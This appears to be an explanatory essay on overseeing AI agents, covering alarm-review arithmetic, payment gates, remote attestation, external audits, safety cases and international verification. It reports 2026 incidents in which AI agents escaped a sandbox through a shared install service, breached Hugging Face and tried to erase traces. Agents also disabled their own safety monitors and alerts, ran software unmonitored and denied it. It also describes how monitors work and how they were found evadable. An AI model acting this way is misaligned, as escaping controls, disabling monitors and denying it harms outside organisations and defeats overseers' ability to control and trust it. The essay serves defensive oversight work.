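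Advice about health often has no such system behind it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT advised an engineer to stop taking seizure medication. A filter could prevent such advice by blocking every answer that mentions stopping a medicine, but it would also block warnings not to stop. A language model could judge each answer in context, but it would make the errors that learned checkers make.

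An AI system could persuade people without sending any single message that should be blocked. For example, a chatbot could send a million voters accurate articles that all favour one candidate, and each article would pass any sensible rule.

Harm can build up over many steps inside a computer too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole action sequences before restoring limited access.

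### How many alarms can people review?

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. A learned checker catches 99 percent of harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.5 percent of harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

false alarms: 99,999 × 0.005 ≈ 500

true alarms: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

The checker classifies about 99.5 percent of all actions correctly, but only about one in 500 of the actions it stops is harmful. If a person needs five minutes to review each stopped action, the company needs about 42 hours of review a day, or more than five full-time reviewers.

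The reviewers will also make mistakes, especially after approving hundreds of harmless actions in a row. If they wrongly approve one in ten of the harmful actions they see, the whole system stops 89 percent of harmful actions instead of 99 percent. A harmful action then gets through about every nine days instead of every hundred. Raising the share of harmful actions the checker catches from 99 to 99.9 percent would hardly change this. Reducing its false alarms might help more, because reviewers would have more time for each case. To produce only one false alarm a day, the checker could wrongly stop no more than 0.001 percent of harmless actions.

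OpenAI's monitoring gives some idea of what such review involves. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and available reasoning, and refer likely violations of critical security boundaries to staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If all 500 false alarms in the example took the full 30 minutes, reviewing them would take 250 hours of work a day.

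Putting an automated investigator between the first checker and the human reviewers can greatly reduce the reviewers' workload. Suppose the investigator clears 95 percent of the false alarms and wrongly clears 2 percent of the true ones. Reviewers then see about 25 false alarms a day, and the two checkers together still catch 97 percent of harmful actions. These figures assume that the investigator does equally well on actions designed to deceive it, which may not hold, because an argument that persuades one language model may well persuade another.

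#### Exact rules for a narrow class

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 actions are payments. An ordinary rule engine can check each one exactly against the company's payment rule. If its code and data are correct, every payment it stops breaks the rule. If 1 percent of payments are legitimate but over the limit, the finance manager gets 20 requests a day, which take her less than two hours. Company policy would require her approval for these payments anyway, so they are not false alarms in the same sense.

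The rule also limits the damage from each mistake. It won't block a fraudulent invoice for 1,800 euros that matches an open order, but it limits the loss to 1,800 euros, and a cap on the daily total can limit the loss from many such invoices.

The exact rule doesn't cover the other 98,000 actions, and extending fixed rules to all of them could be worse than using a learned checker. In the test on unfamiliar cases, Yang's rules raised false alarms about 22 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, the company would have to review about 22,000 false alarms a day. The rate would probably be lower for routine work, because Yang chose difficult cases, but it shows why exact rules work best for a few important kinds of action. The company can use learned checkers for the rest and ask people to review only the alarms about actions that it can't undo.

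### Which assumption failed in the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, from Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic's Claude models also got out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems.

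OpenAI's test environment did not meet the requirement that a gate always be invoked. It blocked direct internet access but let agents install software through a shared internal service that could reach the internet. The agents found a way to send their own requests through that service. The service had become part of the security mechanism, in the terms of Anderson's 1972 study.

Two cases in October are relevant to the requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. The answer makes little difference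 to the design of a gate, because an agent that can switch off its monitor by accident could also do it deliberately.

#### Would attested records have helped?

OPAQUE argues that the Hugging Face incident shows a need for signed records such as TRACE, and the argument has some merit. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a Swarm traces investigation based on public information, reports that the agents tried to remove traces of their work. Records that nobody can delete without being noticed would make that harder.

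But a lack of records was not the main problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says an internal team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people leading the response in early July did not understand its significance. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

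An attested record might even have been falsely reassuring. The shared service had a flaw, but it was approved software, so its measurement at loading would have been correct.

Someone has to read the evidence in time to act on it. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. A case in September is better evidence. A model reached the live internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Even then, the system detected the access only after it had happened.

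### Who should run the checker?

The developer, the customer, an independent auditor or the state could each run a checker, and each has a reasonable claim.

The developer understands the model best and can monitor its internal activity, which a customer who receives only text can't do. It also sees attacks on many customers and can update its defences for all of them at once. But the developer loses money when a checker delays a product. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

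For a payment, the customer has the better claim to control the checker. The purchasing company has the supplier register and the order book, knows its own rules, and loses the money if the checker fails. It can also keep the bank's credentials away from both the agent and its developer. But a small company may not be able to maintain a secure gate, and a dishonest one may want to turn it off. Customers also have little reason to pay for a check that protects only third parties.

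An independent auditor could run the checker for customers who trust neither themselves nor the developer. The auditor would have no reason to approve a payment just to finish a job sooner. But an auditor that routinely runs a checker can't also examine it independently, and somebody has to pay the auditor. An auditor might do better to inspect checkers that others run and hold one of N keys, M of which are needed to change the rules.

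A government can compel a company to submit to checks and doesn't depend on the company's fees. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, while independent examiners work inside the companies. It compares these examiners to the staff the Pentagon stations in its contractors' factories.

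Developers have become more willing to accept government rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements. The UK government's AI Security Institute takes a milder approach in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It offers to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

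A government can set requirements for a checker without running it. If it ran the checker and decided in real time which model outputs could take effect, it would have great power over what people read and do. It could also be slow to correct a mistake, and a fault in a national checker would affect every company at once.

#### The old complaint about trusted computing

People argued about this kind of power long before AI agents. TPMs and remote attestation come from an industry effort called trusted computing, which critics attacked because it can secure a machine against its own owner. For example, a record company could send songs only to computers that proved they were running a player that enforced its copying limits. Richard Stallman, the free software activist, called the technology "treacherous computing". Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher (not the author of the 1972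 study), warned that whoever controlled the infrastructure would gain enormous power, and that software suppliers could use it to stop customers from switching to competitors.

Some critics proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner who was physically present make the machine report that it was running any software she chose. Members of the Trusted Computing Group refused because nobody else could then rely on the reports. Both positions have merit, since the purchasing company's bank wants attestation because the company can't forge it, but the same property lets outsiders dictate what the company runs.

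AI makes this complaint more serious. A developer could refuse to serve any customer who didn't use the developer's own checker, even if a competitor's was better. A government could require chips to reject any model without a licence. This might stop a dangerous model, but it could also suppress one that officials found politically inconvenient.

One safeguard is to limit what the outsider's keys control. The bank can refuse payment orders from a machine with an unapproved checker, but it doesn't need the power to stop the company from changing the software on that machine. If the company makes an unapproved change, it loses the payment service but keeps control of its own computer. The case for stopping the owner from removing a checker is stronger when the checker protects third parties, as in a car. Even then, the owner should be able to find out what the rules are and who can change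 them.

For the purchasing agent, a sensible arrangement would be for the company to run the payment gate and the developer to monitor the model. An auditor should be able to test both and publish what it finds. The state should set minimum requirements where a failure could seriously harm people outside the company.

### What could attestation add to an audit?

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

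Remote attestation could help with that last step. The evaluators could test the repaired monitor, compute its measurement and request proof from OpenAI's machines that they had loaded that version. They would then need to test the repair only once instead of inspecting every machine. Attestation wouldn't show that the repair worked, though, and it wouldn't cover machines that OpenAI had left off the list.

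The Korea Times reports several cases in which OpenAI's agents launched software with monitoring switched off. The server that runs the model could block such software by refusing requests from any program that can't prove it has loaded the monitor. The agent could still disable the monitor after loading it, so it would be safer to run the monitor on the server, where the agent can't change it.

Signed records can't give auditors access that a company refuses. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the part of the Hugging Face incident between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although relevant activity had begun in May. In a later pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose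 the redactions.

Newer agreements improve on some of these terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of firms but objects that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

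Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Tamper-evident records would help most with the third claim, because an auditor can't conclude from a log with missing entries that something never happened. They would help much less with the other claims, which depend on how the models learn and reason.

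Payment is another weak point, because a signature proves who wrote a report but can't make the writer independent. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already have a joint business group. Some evaluators argue in an open letter that firms doing this work should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

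Courts may also need these records. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. If only the developer keeps the logs, a court has to decide whether to believe them. A hash of the log, deposited with an outside party on the day of each incident, would at least show whether anyone had changed the log later.

### How would a gate fit into a safety case?

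*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use similar arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be hard.

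Parts of the proposal resemble gates and signed records. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, developers would keep transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage, and live monitors could pause a run automatically. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run would also pause if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. This is stricter than requiring a majority, but all the managers work for the company that wants the run to succeed.

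Those guidelines cover only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each step from research to internal use to public release. It says the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain access to the outside world.

A safety case for the purchasing agent could be much narrower. Suppose the company wants to show that the agent can't lose it more than 10,000 euros in a day. It would have to support at least five claims:

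1. Every payment passes through the gate, because the bank accepts only orders signed with the gate's key.
2. The checker applies the limits correctly, as tests or a formal proof show.
3. The approved checker is running, as remote attestation shows.
4. The limits are right, because the finance department has reviewed them.
5. Nobody has stolen or misused the keys.

If the company is 95 percent confident in each claim and its doubts are independent, it should be only about 77 percent confident that all five hold, since 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. Better attestation hardware might raise its confidence in the third claim to 99.9 percent, but its confidence in all five would rise only to about 81 percent. The company might gain more by spending the money on finding forgotten bank credentials.

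The safety case also holds only for the deployment it describes. If the company later gives the agent a credit card, the first claim becomes false and the argument fails, even though the checker and its attestation are unchanged. A useful safety case therefore lists the changes that would require a new case.

### Could states check each other's compliance?

States that agreed to limit AI would have a harder version of the bank's problem, because each would have to trust evidence from machines that a rival controls. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere conclude that states can't yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but probably could within about five years if they made a serious effort. They are much less optimistic about detailed rules for AI in weapons.

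Under one scheme in the report, states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build a mutually verified data centre that could run computations on secret information without revealing it. The hardware might, for example, record hashes of a training run's data and code. The shared data centre could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and report only whether they matched the record and complied with the agreement.

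Ordinary attestation wouldn't be enough for this, because it relies on a manufacturer's key. China would have little reason to accept a report signed with an American chip maker's key, and the United States would have the same objection to a Chinese one. Harack and colleagues therefore consider having both sides verify the hardware and code. Both would presumably have to inspect the designs, rebuild the software from its source code, take apart randomly chosen chips and guard the building together. A state has far more money than the researchers who broke server chips with second-hand equipment, so neither side could safely leave the other alone with the machines.

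Narrow-purpose hardware makes this more realistic, because two hostile governments are more likely to agree that a small device does only what it should than to agree the same about a modern GPU with all its firmware. The same reasoning applies to keeping a checker small.

The agreement would still have to deal with undeclared data centres. A hidden machine produces no attestation, and proving that no such machine exists is much harder than proving what a known one did. Satellite images and intelligence can reveal large building projects and power supplies, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which would make those sites harder to find.

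Weapons are harder still to oversee. An army is unlikely to let a rival examine the software in its drones, since the rival might learn how to defeat them. Even if the army allowed an inspection, it could install different software afterward, and nobody could rely on a drone in combat to report accurately what it was running.
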